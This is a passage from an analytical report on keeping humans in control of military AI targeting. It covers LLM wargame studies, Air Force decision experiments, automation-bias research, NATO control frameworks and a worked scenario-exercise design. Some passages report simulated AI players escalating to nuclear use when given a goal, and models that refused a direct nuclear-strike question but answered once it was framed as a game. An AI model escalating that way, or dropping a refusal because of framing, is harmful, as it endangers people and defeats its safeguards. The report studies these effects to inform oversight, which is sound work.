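Payne's models never had to decide whether a person or a machine should fire, so the results are not direct evidence about that choice. They are relevant because they show how strongly a simulated player's decisions can depend on how the game is designed.

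### Three small tests with a different objective

For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran three versions of a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI players on both sides. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

In the first version, the players set their own goals. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

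League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objective rather than a built-in tendency of the models. Panda and Reddie had offered another explanation, that models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

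Each version had only a few runs, and League and Dawson say plainly that these can't settle the matter. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because their players could write any move they liked and, in the first two versions, had no assigned goal. Setting out the combinations shows what is missing:

| | Players set their own goals | The game assigns a goal |
|---|---|---|
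| **Players write their own moves** | League and Dawson's first two tests: no war | League and Dawson's third test: nuclear use |
| **Players choose from a menu** | Neither study tried this | Payne: frequent nuclear use |

The third test suggests that models can escalate without a menu. These games don't show whether a menu makes escalation more likely when the players have no assigned goal. League and Dawson propose filling in the whole table by running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of one model.

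Lamparth and colleagues provide some older evidence on the missing combination, because they also ran the Stanford game without the president's three priorities while keeping the menu of orders. Adding the priorities led GPT-3.5 to choose automatic fire in about 14 more games per hundred and to fire at Chinese vessels in about 17 more. GPT-4 became less likely to choose two of the orders to hold fire, but not significantly more likely to choose anything else. So for at least one model, an objective that put the sailors' safety first seems to have shifted the firing decision towards the machine.

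Humans may well respond in the same way. An admiral whose orders put the crew first has a reason to prefer the faster system, and a general who must win a border dispute on his own terms has a reason to reject compromise. But every human team in the Stanford game received the president's priorities, and League and Dawson had no human players. Testing this would require giving teams of officers the same crisis with different objectives. The test would be useful even to people with no interest in language models, because officers' willingness to let a machine fire in an exercise may only reflect its designers' decision to rank speed and survival above everything else.

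### Whether simulated players can replace officers

On present evidence, simulated players can't replace officers in wargames used to decide who should keep a function. The models of 2024 failed to represent people with different values, and they disagreed with each other about who fires. Newer models may do better, and Lamparth and colleagues expected the quality of the conversations to improve. But neither Payne nor League and Dawson compared their models with human players, so their work gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

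Running more games doesn't fix this error. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong result. The only way to discover the error is to compare the model with something else. For this question that means human officers, so the researchers have to run the exercise they hoped to avoid.

The wording of the task can also determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models. Several refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear attack, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. An officer might also answer differently in a game than in a real crisis, but others can ask the officer why and compare the answer with decisions from the rest of the officer's career.

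Simulated officers have a further limitation that better models would not remove. When a panel of real officers says that a person must approve each shot, their answer is informative partly because officers would give such orders, work under them and answer for the results. A simulated officer would do none of these things. Even a model that predicted officers' answers perfectly would provide only second-hand evidence of their opinion, and it would need updating as that opinion changed.

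Language models can still make exercises with humans cheaper and better. Panda and Reddie would use them to write scenarios, anticipate players' questions and find contradictions before a game begins. A few hundred simulated runs of the Stanford game might have revealed, for example, that players wanted different rules for missiles and boats. In one of the published GPT-3.5 conversations, a simulated deputy secretary of defence proposes keeping some defences under manual control and letting others fire automatically. The answer sheet had no good way to record that choice.

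The models are also worth studying for their own sake if armed forces are going to consult them. Keating reports that the top American general in South Korea has said he regularly uses ChatGPT to help with command decisions. If officers asked a model whether to put a ship's defences on automatic fire, the choice of model would matter a good deal, because GPT-3.5 leaned towards automatic fire and GPT-4 towards a human decision. It would matter just as much whether the officers questioned the advice, which a game with only simulated players can't measure.

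## Experiments on time pressure and the number of people deciding

UNIDIR's panels did not test whether the person in the loop would notice a bad recommendation, but experiments have measured how many bad recommendations people accept and how long they take to decide with and without software. Anyone who wants a person to approve each attack needs both measurements, because someone without time to check the recommendations will approve the bad ones too.

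### How much faster software made the crews

In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The Air Force divides the work of command into 52 kinds of decision, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each experiment that year studied one of them:

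- **DASH 1** (April): which actions against something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. This overlaps with the legal and risk checks in UNIDIR's "target" step.
- **DASH 2** (July): which available weapon is best for destroying an identified target.
- **DASH 3** (September): how to carry out the attack, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment. Battle managers worked through a simulated combat scenario with their usual tools, then did a similar one with software that four companies and a military team had written during the event. With the new software, their average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The software produced three times as many valid solutions, and the officer in charge said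 its errors were "on par with human error".

The results of the later experiments, as officials reported them, look like this:

| | Crews without the software | Software |
|---|---|---|
| **DASH 2: time** | 10 or 16 minutes, depending on who was speaking | Under 10 seconds |
| **DASH 2: quality** | About as accurate as the software | One company's tool produced about 70% valid recommendations |
| **DASH 3: time** | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
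| **DASH 3: quality** | 48% of plans usable | 97% usable for the best tool |

The figures for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as the human teams. But Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that runs DASH, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten plans and the operators three. He said the software took 8 seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times faster, whereas the programme's director told DefenseScoop it was 16 times faster. These numbers may describe different tools or different stages of the work.

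Claude was also more cautious about the quality of the machine-made plans, which he said "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud that would interfere with its guidance. He said a person would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to check for such problems.

This doesn't contradict the official claim that the software was as accurate as people, because people under pressure also make poor plans, and fewer than half of theirs in DASH 3 were usable. But the software's test in that experiment was easier than the 97 per cent figure suggests. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official release, says the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. The best tool may therefore have faced few problems of the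 kind Claude described. The release also compares the best tool with typical human performance and gives no figure for the average tool.

There are other reasons to treat the gains as rough estimates. Crews in the first experiment always worked without the software before using it, so practice may explain part of their improvement. In the second, the developers often sat beside the battle managers and changed the software in response to their comments, so the people testing it had also helped to shape it.

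The public reports don't give the share of bad recommendations that battle managers caught, which is the most serious gap for deciding who should approve an attack. The Department of War says the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions while keeping humans "at the center of the process", but without that share, readers can't tell whether those humans were correcting the software or just passing its output along.

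In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three decisions in one experiment, called MASH. The first tool proposed actions, the second matched weapons to them, and the third built the plan. An officer quoted in EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six in that time. The analysis was still under way in July, according to Host's *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (2026).

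Checking matters more when tools are chained. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors that nobody corrects, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time.

### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

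The aid gave no warning for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls failing to act because the machine gave no warning an *omission error*. In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students made an average of 3.92 *commission errors* by following these wrong instructions.

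The experimenters had told the students that the instruments were always right but the aid was not. The students even underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 per cent when it was 94. So distrusting a machine in general doesn't stop people from relying on it in the moment. The aid still helped overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A commander could reasonably want the software for its average performance and still worry about the errors it introduces.

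Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the same question with a military task and a much larger sample. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it was their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

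People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most. These results compare different people, so they don't prove that a short course on AI would make an operator trust the algorithm too much. But an armed force should probably test whether it would before relying on one.

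The general public doesn't identify aircraft for a living, which is why a repeat of the experiment with future officers is valuable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The results cover the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves:

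| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the useful one for a commander, because the first includes rounds in which the advice was correct, so nobody could make this error.

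Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a sign that both groups were too reluctant to accept good advice. The figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The analysis has 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 expected if it counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of nine conditions). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

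They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets did better, without claiming to have proved it. Another possibility is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, and the public only 52 per cent, little better than chance. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets finished theirs.

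The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in a real unit, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. The result therefore also shows how much a reassuring label can influence decisions.

Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, compared with 8 per cent for the cadets. The students were busy with a joystick, and their aid was usually right. The cadets had only one task, and they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Many targeting tools show the operator a recommendation first. The cadets' error rate may therefore be too low an estimate for an operator who opens a list of targets that software has already ranked.

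Over-reliance on automated systems and unjustified distrust of them have both contributed to real deaths. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system and a habit of defaulting to its automatic settings killed three people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

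### Why a second person may add little

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested an obvious remedy, having two people check, in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Skitka gives the details in the NASA report. The experiment used the same kind of simulated flight, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair had to watch the instruments. The pilot also flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot solved multiplication problems in place of a real co-pilot's other duties.

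Averaged over everyone, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Working in a pair had no statistically significant effect on either number.

If a person working alone follows 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54 per cent, then pairs who followed one only when both members independently accepted it would follow about 29 per cent, or 1.8 of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect a drop of that size, which makes the result surprising, but it could easily have missed an improvement of half an error.

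Students doing arithmetic may be poor substitutes for a trained crew. Professional pilots working in pairs also made these errors in a related NASA simulation, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

A short formula explains how a second check can fail. Suppose each of two deciders misses a given error with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Then:

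probability that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both people would miss if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance, the amount by which the actual chance that both miss exceeds the first term. It equals the correlation multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of each person's misses.

A second decider also has a cost. If one objection is enough to stop a strike, two people will stop more good strikes than one person would. The probability that at least one of them objects is twice the individual rate minus the probability that both do. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two officers, that each decider misses 10 per cent of bad strikes, and that each also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones:

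| Correlation | Both miss a bad strike | At least one rejects a good strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second officer has a 55 per cent chance of missing an error that the first has missed. The results for Skitka's pairs roughly matched the last row, though co-pilots who noticed errors but kept quiet would have produced the same result.

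Two officers can make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other. If both watch the same blurred video of a truck, they will tend to misread it in the same way, because the picture is hard for anyone to make out. If both first see the software's label, "rocket launcher", they share another source of error. The second officer may also be swayed by knowing that a superior has already approved the strike.

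The software's agreement can look like independent confirmation when it isn't. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a mathematical model from MIT researchers in which a team can perform worse when the person doesn't realise that the AI is repeating something they already believe. For example, a radiologist with a wrong diagnosis may take the AI's agreement as confirmation. The same could happen to an officer who thinks a truck is a launcher because of its shape, if the software also relies on its shape. This result is theoretical, not a measurement of officers, but it fits the formula.

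Commanders can try to lower the correlation by having each decider record a judgement before seeing the software's answer or the other person's. They can also give each one different evidence, such as the video to one and the truck's movements over the past week to the other. Skitka's experiment didn't test these measures, and the size of their effect in a real targeting cell is unknown.

### How many reviewers an approval needs

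Checking also takes staff time, which is easy to estimate:

reviewers needed = cases per hour × hours per review × reviews per case

Checking 60 cases an hour at three minutes each takes 180 minutes of work per hour, so the unit needs three reviewers if one person checks each case and six if two people do.

Three reviewers are enough only if they work without a pause and cases arrive at regular intervals. In practice, cases come in bursts. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that "we get so many taskings at once". Three fully occupied reviewers can never clear a backlog, but a fourth would cut each person's workload to 75 per cent of capacity and leave some time for a difficult case.

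A commander who can't add reviewers has to shorten the reviews. Two people reviewing sixty cases an hour can spend two minutes on each. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. One person checking 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, and giving each one three minutes would take 300 people.

Nobody would work that way, because the software also ranks its solutions. A unit that checked only the top three for each of the 20 problems would have 60 cases and could manage with three reviewers. But the ranking would then determine which options people see. A safer plan ranked fourth would never reach anyone, and the reviewers could not know they had missed it. The programme's director described the aim of MASH as presenting commanders with the "highest quality menu of decisions", and selecting the options on that menu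 gives the software a good deal of influence over what commanders choose.

Adding a proper review also reduces the speed advantage. On Claude's figures, software cut the time to produce plans from 16 minutes to 8 seconds, making it 120 times faster. A three-minute human check brings the total to 3 minutes and 8 seconds, which is still about five times faster than before. A unit could use part of the time saved to check more carefully, or use all of it on more targets. The officer in MASH measured the benefit by the number of extra tasks his team completed, which suggests that units will be strongly tempted to use the time on more targets.

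A commander with six reviewers and sixty cases an hour can have each case checked twice for three minutes or once for six. Suppose that a three-minute review misses 10 per cent of errors. If the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is 0.5, the double check misses 5.5 per cent, so a single six-minute review is better only if it misses fewer than that. None of these experiments shows which is better, because none reports the effect of giving people more time for the same task. Kahn and colleagues allowed 7 or 10 seconds but also varied how much of the aircraft was visible, and they don't report a separate effect for the extra three seconds. The DASH experiments measured how long people took, but did not compare how well they decided under different deadlines.

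### What this means for a rule that a person must approve

If a treaty or national policy required a person to approve every attack, a government could comply by giving one officer at a screen a few seconds to decide on each target. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. The experiments suggest what an approval would need to avoid this.

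Telling people to be careful would not be enough. Skitka's crew experiment also varied what the experimenters told participants. Those told that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they *must* check them followed 3.31, which was not significantly better. Putting the word "Verify" on the screen next to every instruction had no effect.

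Explaining the errors did help people follow fewer wrong instructions. A third group, who learned what omission and commission errors were and how to avoid them, still followed an average of 2.59, or 43 per cent of the wrong instructions they received. The explanation did not reduce omission errors.

This last point matters for an approval rule because a person approves or rejects only what the machine recommends. Suppose that software correctly identifies a launcher but fails to flag the school bus beside it. The officer receives a correct recommendation and no warning. Requiring the officer's approval does little to correct this omission unless the officer also has the time and the duty to look at the scene.

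To look at the scene, the officer needs information they can assess. DASH 2 included warships, army missile batteries, satellites and cyber operations alongside aircraft. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that the software made him think of options from outside the Air Force, but that he lacked the training to make full use of them. He was praising the tool, which did widen his choices. But someone who doesn't know what a weapon can do is less likely to notice when the software recommends the wrong one.

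Better software doesn't necessarily fix the weakness of the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, one tool makes a bad recommendation in 10 per cent of cases, and its reviewers miss a tenth of them. A better tool errs in only 2 per cent of cases, but its reviewers have grown complacent and miss half. With either tool, 1 per cent of all recommendations are bad ones that a person has approved, but the human check contributes much less with the better tool.

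Quick approvals can still be useful. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice even though they had only seconds. For a simple question with a visible answer, such as whether an aircraft has the enemy's tail shape, a trained person can catch many mistakes with a brief look. Seconds are much less likely to be enough to judge whether the expected harm to a village is excessive, and none of these experiments tested that kind of judgement.

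A rule could therefore set conditions for the approval itself. It could limit the number of cases per reviewer, require access to the original sensor data, and have reviewers record their own view before seeing the software's recommendation. Supervisors could also add known false targets to training exercises and count how many the reviewers approve when working alone and in pairs. That would give a unit its own values for *p* and *r*, which the public reports on DASH don't provide.

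## A worked example that varies environment, timing, location and number of deciders

A rule that a person must approve attacks also has to specify which attacks it covers, and that depends on the circumstances. The exercises described so far make it hard to isolate the effect of each circumstance, because UNIDIR used four scenarios for five circumstances and SIPRI changed several features of a weapon at once. A better-controlled exercise is not especially difficult to design, and it starts with a grid of functions and situations, a tool from the study of how people work with machines.

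### Which functions can occur in which situations

The grid belongs to cognitive work analysis, a set of methods for studying complicated work such as running a control room. According to *Cognitive Work Analysis Across the System Life Cycle*, it maps the limits within which people could reasonably do a job, whereas other methods describe how people do it now or prescribe how they should. Its supporters claim that the resulting designs help people adapt to situations nobody foresaw. Naikar's *Cognitive Work Analysis*, an essay for Australia's defence science organisation, discusses its use in designing teams. Jenkins applied it to military command and control, where the system includes both people and machines.

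The grid itself is called a *contextual activity template*. Functions run down the side and situations run along the top. The analyst marks the cells where a function can occur and those where it usually does, and can then add who or what is able to perform it. A simple version for the strike on the rocket launcher might look like this:

| Function | Before launch | In flight, with a radio link | In flight, without a link |
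|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person or machine | Person or machine | Machine |
| Fix and track | Person or machine | Person or machine | Machine |
| Target (final checks) | Person or machine, but the result may be out of date on arrival | Person or machine | Machine |
| Engage | Cannot occur | Person or machine | Machine |
| Assess | Cannot occur | Person or machine | Machine, unless people have another source of information |

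The grid doesn't determine who *should* perform each function, but it keeps designers from asking about options that are impossible. Once the link is lost, for example, a person can't approve the shot at the last moment. An expert who wants that approval must either accept one given before launch or oppose the attack, so the answer sheet has to offer both options.

### What NATO's researchers mean by control

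Even where a person can perform a function, that person may not have much control. NATO's Science and Technology Organization has had at least two groups working on this problem. One of them broke human control down into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list as follows:

- The person can choose among the possible courses of action.
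- The person can change what the system does, either live or by setting limits in advance.
- The person has time to take in the information, decide and act.
- The person understands the situation.
- The person understands the system, including how good its information is.
- The person can predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

Each of these is a matter of degree. An officer with a working link and two minutes to decide may score well on the second and badly on the third. Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, also describe *nominal* human control, in which someone is present mainly to satisfy a policy but lacks the time, understanding or ability to affect the outcome.

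A later group from NATO's Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel, HFM-330, spent four years on the subject. Its final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025 and came out on 14 January 2026. It classifies human control by whether it is exercised live or beforehand, by one person or several, and directly or indirectly. The first two distinctions are close to the timing and number factors in this exercise.

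The report's scenarios begin with an armed ground robot in a tunnel. Radio usually works badly underground, so people may have to set the robot's limits before it goes in. Boardman and McNeish list other reasons live supervision can fail. A threat may arrive too fast for a person to respond, there may be more machines than people can watch, or the information may be too complex to follow. In such cases people may only be able to exercise control beforehand, and they have to anticipate the legal and moral problems that could arise later.

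HFM-330 identified 17 possible ways to maintain control, ranging from technical design to training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group found no universal solution. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) takes a similar view. It proposes five patterns of control and argues that control can vary with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines available.

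This casts doubt on a single fixed list of human-only functions, but it doesn't establish what a government should require in a particular setting. The six dimensions are more useful for that decision, because designers can use them to check whether a person could in practice perform a function that the experts want to keep human.

### A controller that sets the amount of checking

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes another approach, in which a software controller decides, target by target, which steps a person has to check. The controller is intended for a large war with thousands of targets a day. If an analyst had to inspect every target that AI detects, targets would wait in a queue while the enemy moved or fired.

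The controller uses two inputs. One is the AI's confidence that it has identified a target, and the other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial. Each can be low, moderate or high, which makes nine combinations and nine rules. When both are low, the controller requires maximum human involvement, and when both are high, it requires the minimum:

- **Maximum:** a person verifies the output of every stage.
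- **Moderate:** a person steps in if the AI's confidence or its assessment of the risks misses a strict threshold.
- **Minimum:** the AI performs every stage up to the final authorisation.

An officer always makes the final decision to fire, at all three settings.

The controller uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 is half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate. Four of the nine rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Minimum involvement counts as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1. If three of the four rules call for moderate involvement and one for maximum, the weighted average is 0.625. The controller chooses the maximum only above 0.75 and the minimum only below 0.25, so this target gets moderate involvement. The blending prevents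 a tiny change in confidence from causing a sudden change in the output.

The proposal sensibly directs scarce attention to doubtful cases. But the town and the civilians affect the nine rules only through the commander's dial, which Lowrance and colleagues expect to stay in one position for some time. If the launcher drives from a field into a town, the AI may be just as confident that it is a launcher. The controller would then require no more checking than before, unless the commander remembered to turn the dial. The controller's designers note that it could take other inputs, including the risk of civilian harm, which would help.

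The confidence score is another weak point. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that AI makes mistakes on images unlike those in its training data, such as half-hidden vehicles in winter when it learned from exposed ones in summer. If it makes these mistakes with high confidence, as it can, the controller would reduce human checking where it matters most. When the AI misses a target, the controller has no score to act on. Lowrance and colleagues would have analysts spot-check the sensor data to find these cases.

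At the minimum setting, the authorising officer also relies on information that no other person has verified. The officer's approval could be real or nominal, depending on the time and evidence available. Lowrance and colleagues left experiments with the controller to future work, so their paper doesn't show how well such officers would do.

Someone also has to write the nine rules. A scenario exercise is one way to find out what they should be and whether two inputs are enough.

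### Sixteen versions of one attack

Suppose that a government wants a policy on which functions a person must keep when its forces attack a rocket launcher with a drone. The designers keep the launcher, the drone and the expected military advantage the same throughout. They vary four factors, each with two variants:

- **Environment:** open ground with few civilians, or a town.
- **Timing:** a day to decide, or two minutes.
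- **Location:** a fixed target with a working radio link, or a moving target without one.
- **Number:** one decider, or two who judge independently.

This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 scenarios. Each expert judges five steps in every scenario, for a total of 80 judgements. Experts answer privately before any discussion, and each gets the scenarios in a different random order, so that tiredness and earlier answers don't always affect the same scenarios.

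The designers have to settle some details first. When there is no link, the two minutes must end at launch, because nobody can change anything after that. The two deciders need separate evidence as well as separate rooms, since people who look at the same blurred picture tend to miss the same errors. The answer sheet needs a "do not attack" box, so that nobody who objects to the whole strike has to tick "full direct control" instead.

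The location factor changes the target's movement and the radio link together. The designers should knowingly accept this flaw, because separating the two would double the exercise to 32 scenarios and 160 judgements. Adding an "uncertain" variant to each of the four original factors, as in UNIDIR's catalogue, would make 81 scenarios and 405 judgements.

Four levels of control over five steps allow 1,024 possible arrangements in each scenario, or 16,384 across all sixteen, which is too many for a panel to judge one by one. The designers can instead ask each expert which arrangement they prefer, and record each expert's five answers together, because the right level for one step may depend on the others.

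### What the ratings might show

The ratings below are invented and cover only the *target* step, the last legal and risk checks before firing. Each is the median answer of an imaginary panel, where 1 means off the loop, 2 on the loop, 3 in the loop and 4 full direct control.

| | Fixed target, link, one decider | Fixed target, link, two deciders | Moving target, no link, one decider | Moving target, no link, two deciders |
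|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open ground, a day** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Open ground, two minutes** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Town, a day** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Town, two minutes** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A *main effect* is the average change in the ratings when one factor changes and the others take all their values equally often. The ratings for the eight town scenarios add up to 24, an average of 3, and those for the eight on open ground add up to 14, an average of 1.75. The main effect of the town is therefore 3 − 1.75 = 1.25 levels towards stricter control.

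The same calculation for timing gives 19 ÷ 8 for both a day and two minutes, so the main effect is zero. Timing still mattered a good deal to the panel, but its effects in the two environments cancel out. On open ground, the average falls from 2.25 with a day to 1.25 with two minutes, a change of −1. In the town, it rises from 2.5 to 3.5, a change of +1.

This is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Its size here is the difference between the two changes:

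interaction = (change in the town) − (change on open ground) = 1 − (−1) = 2

The panel might have reasoned that software can safely make a rushed check on open ground, because few civilians are at risk and a person would only slow things down. It might also have reasoned that a person has to make the checks in a town, because the same rush leaves no chance to correct the software's mistakes. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to accept more risk, and so less checking, in an intense battle in open terrain, which fits the imaginary panel's answers for open ground. They also expect caution in a crowded town. When an emergency happens in a town, their two inputs conflict, and only the commander's dial determines which takes priority.

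The bottom row of the table needs another look for a different reason. With one decider, the panel wants an officer to make every final check personally, in the scenarios that leave the least time for it. The designers should ask the panel whether a person could make those checks properly in two minutes. If not, the human control would be in name only, and the experts may really mean "do not attack".

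### What a smaller exercise would have missed

At three minutes per judgement, 80 judgements take four hours, which is a lot to ask of a busy lawyer or pilot. The designers could use two common methods to reduce the number of scenarios.

A *balanced half* keeps eight of the sixteen scenarios. If the starting point is open ground, a day, a fixed target with a link, and one decider, the half contains the scenarios that differ from it in none, two or all four of the factors. Each variant still appears in four of the eight, so the main effects are easy to calculate.

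Interactions between two factors are harder to estimate. In these eight scenarios, environment and timing match (both changed or both unchanged) exactly when location and number match. The interaction between environment and timing therefore comes from the same comparison as the interaction between location and number, and no analysis of these answers can tell them apart. The same is true of environment with location and timing with number, and of environment with number and timing with location.

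The eight remaining ratings in the invented table give an interaction of 1.5 between the town and the two minutes, and also 1.5 between location and number. In the full table, the first interaction is 2 and the second is −0.5, so the 1.5 is the sum of the two. A researcher who attributed all of it to location and number would think that interaction was positive when it is negative.

*Changing one factor at a time* takes only five scenarios, the starting point and one for each change. It shows no interactions at all, because no scenario combines two changes. In the table, the starting point is 2, the town alone is 3, and two minutes alone is 1. Adding the separate changes gives a forecast for a town with two minutes:

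2 + 1 − 1 = 2

Under that forecast, software could make the final checks while a person only supervised. But the panel's answer for that scenario was 4, the strictest level.

| Design | Scenarios | Judgements per expert | Time needed | Effect of two minutes | Interaction of town and two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 16 | 80 | 4 hours | 0 | 2 |
| Balanced half | 8 | 40 | 2 hours | 0.25 | 1.5, mixed with another interaction |
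| One factor at a time | 5 | 25 | 1¼ hours | −1 | Not measurable |

Smaller designs are also more easily upset by careless or unusual answers. If each rating has a random error of typical size σ, independent of the others, then the typical error in a main effect is:

σ × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of scenarios on the two sides of the comparison. The full design compares eight scenarios with eight, which gives a standard error of 0.5σ. The half design compares four with four, which gives about 0.71σ. Changing one factor at a time compares one scenario with one other, which gives about 1.41σ. To match the full design's precision, that approach would need eight times as many experts, or 200 judgements for every 80 in the full design.

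Splitting the work is probably the best compromise. Half the experts judge the balanced half of the scenarios and the rest judge the other eight. Each expert makes 40 judgements, but the panel covers all sixteen scenarios, so the designers can separate the interactions between pairs of factors. This works only if the two groups are similar. If most of the lawyers were in one group, differences between professions could look like differences between scenarios. The designers should therefore randomly divide the members of each profession between the groups.

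### Levels are ranks

All of these averages treat the four levels as evenly spaced, although they are only ranks. Full direct control is stricter than in the loop, which is stricter than on the loop, but nobody has measured the gaps. Going from off the loop to on the loop adds a person to a task that had none, and many experts would call that a much bigger step than going from approving a check to carrying it out.

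The main effect of timing shows how much this can matter. It was zero with the levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4. Any other numbers in the same order are just as legitimate:

- With 1, 4, 5 and 6, having no person involved is far below everything else. The effect of two minutes becomes −0.75, so time pressure seems to loosen control.
- With 1, 2, 3 and 6, full direct control is far above everything else. The effect becomes +0.5, so time pressure seems to tighten control.

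The answers haven't changed, only the numbers attached to them.

The interaction between the town and the two minutes is more robust. It is 3.5 with the first set of numbers and 3 with the second, and it would stay positive with any other set in the right order. This is because going from a day to two minutes lowers the level in all four comparisons on open ground in the table and raises it in all four in the town. Designers can report results this way, as counts of how often the level rose, fell or stayed the same. They should also publish how many experts chose each level, because a median of 2 from a panel of nine could conceal four members who wanted a person to approve.

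### Three rules for the same ratings

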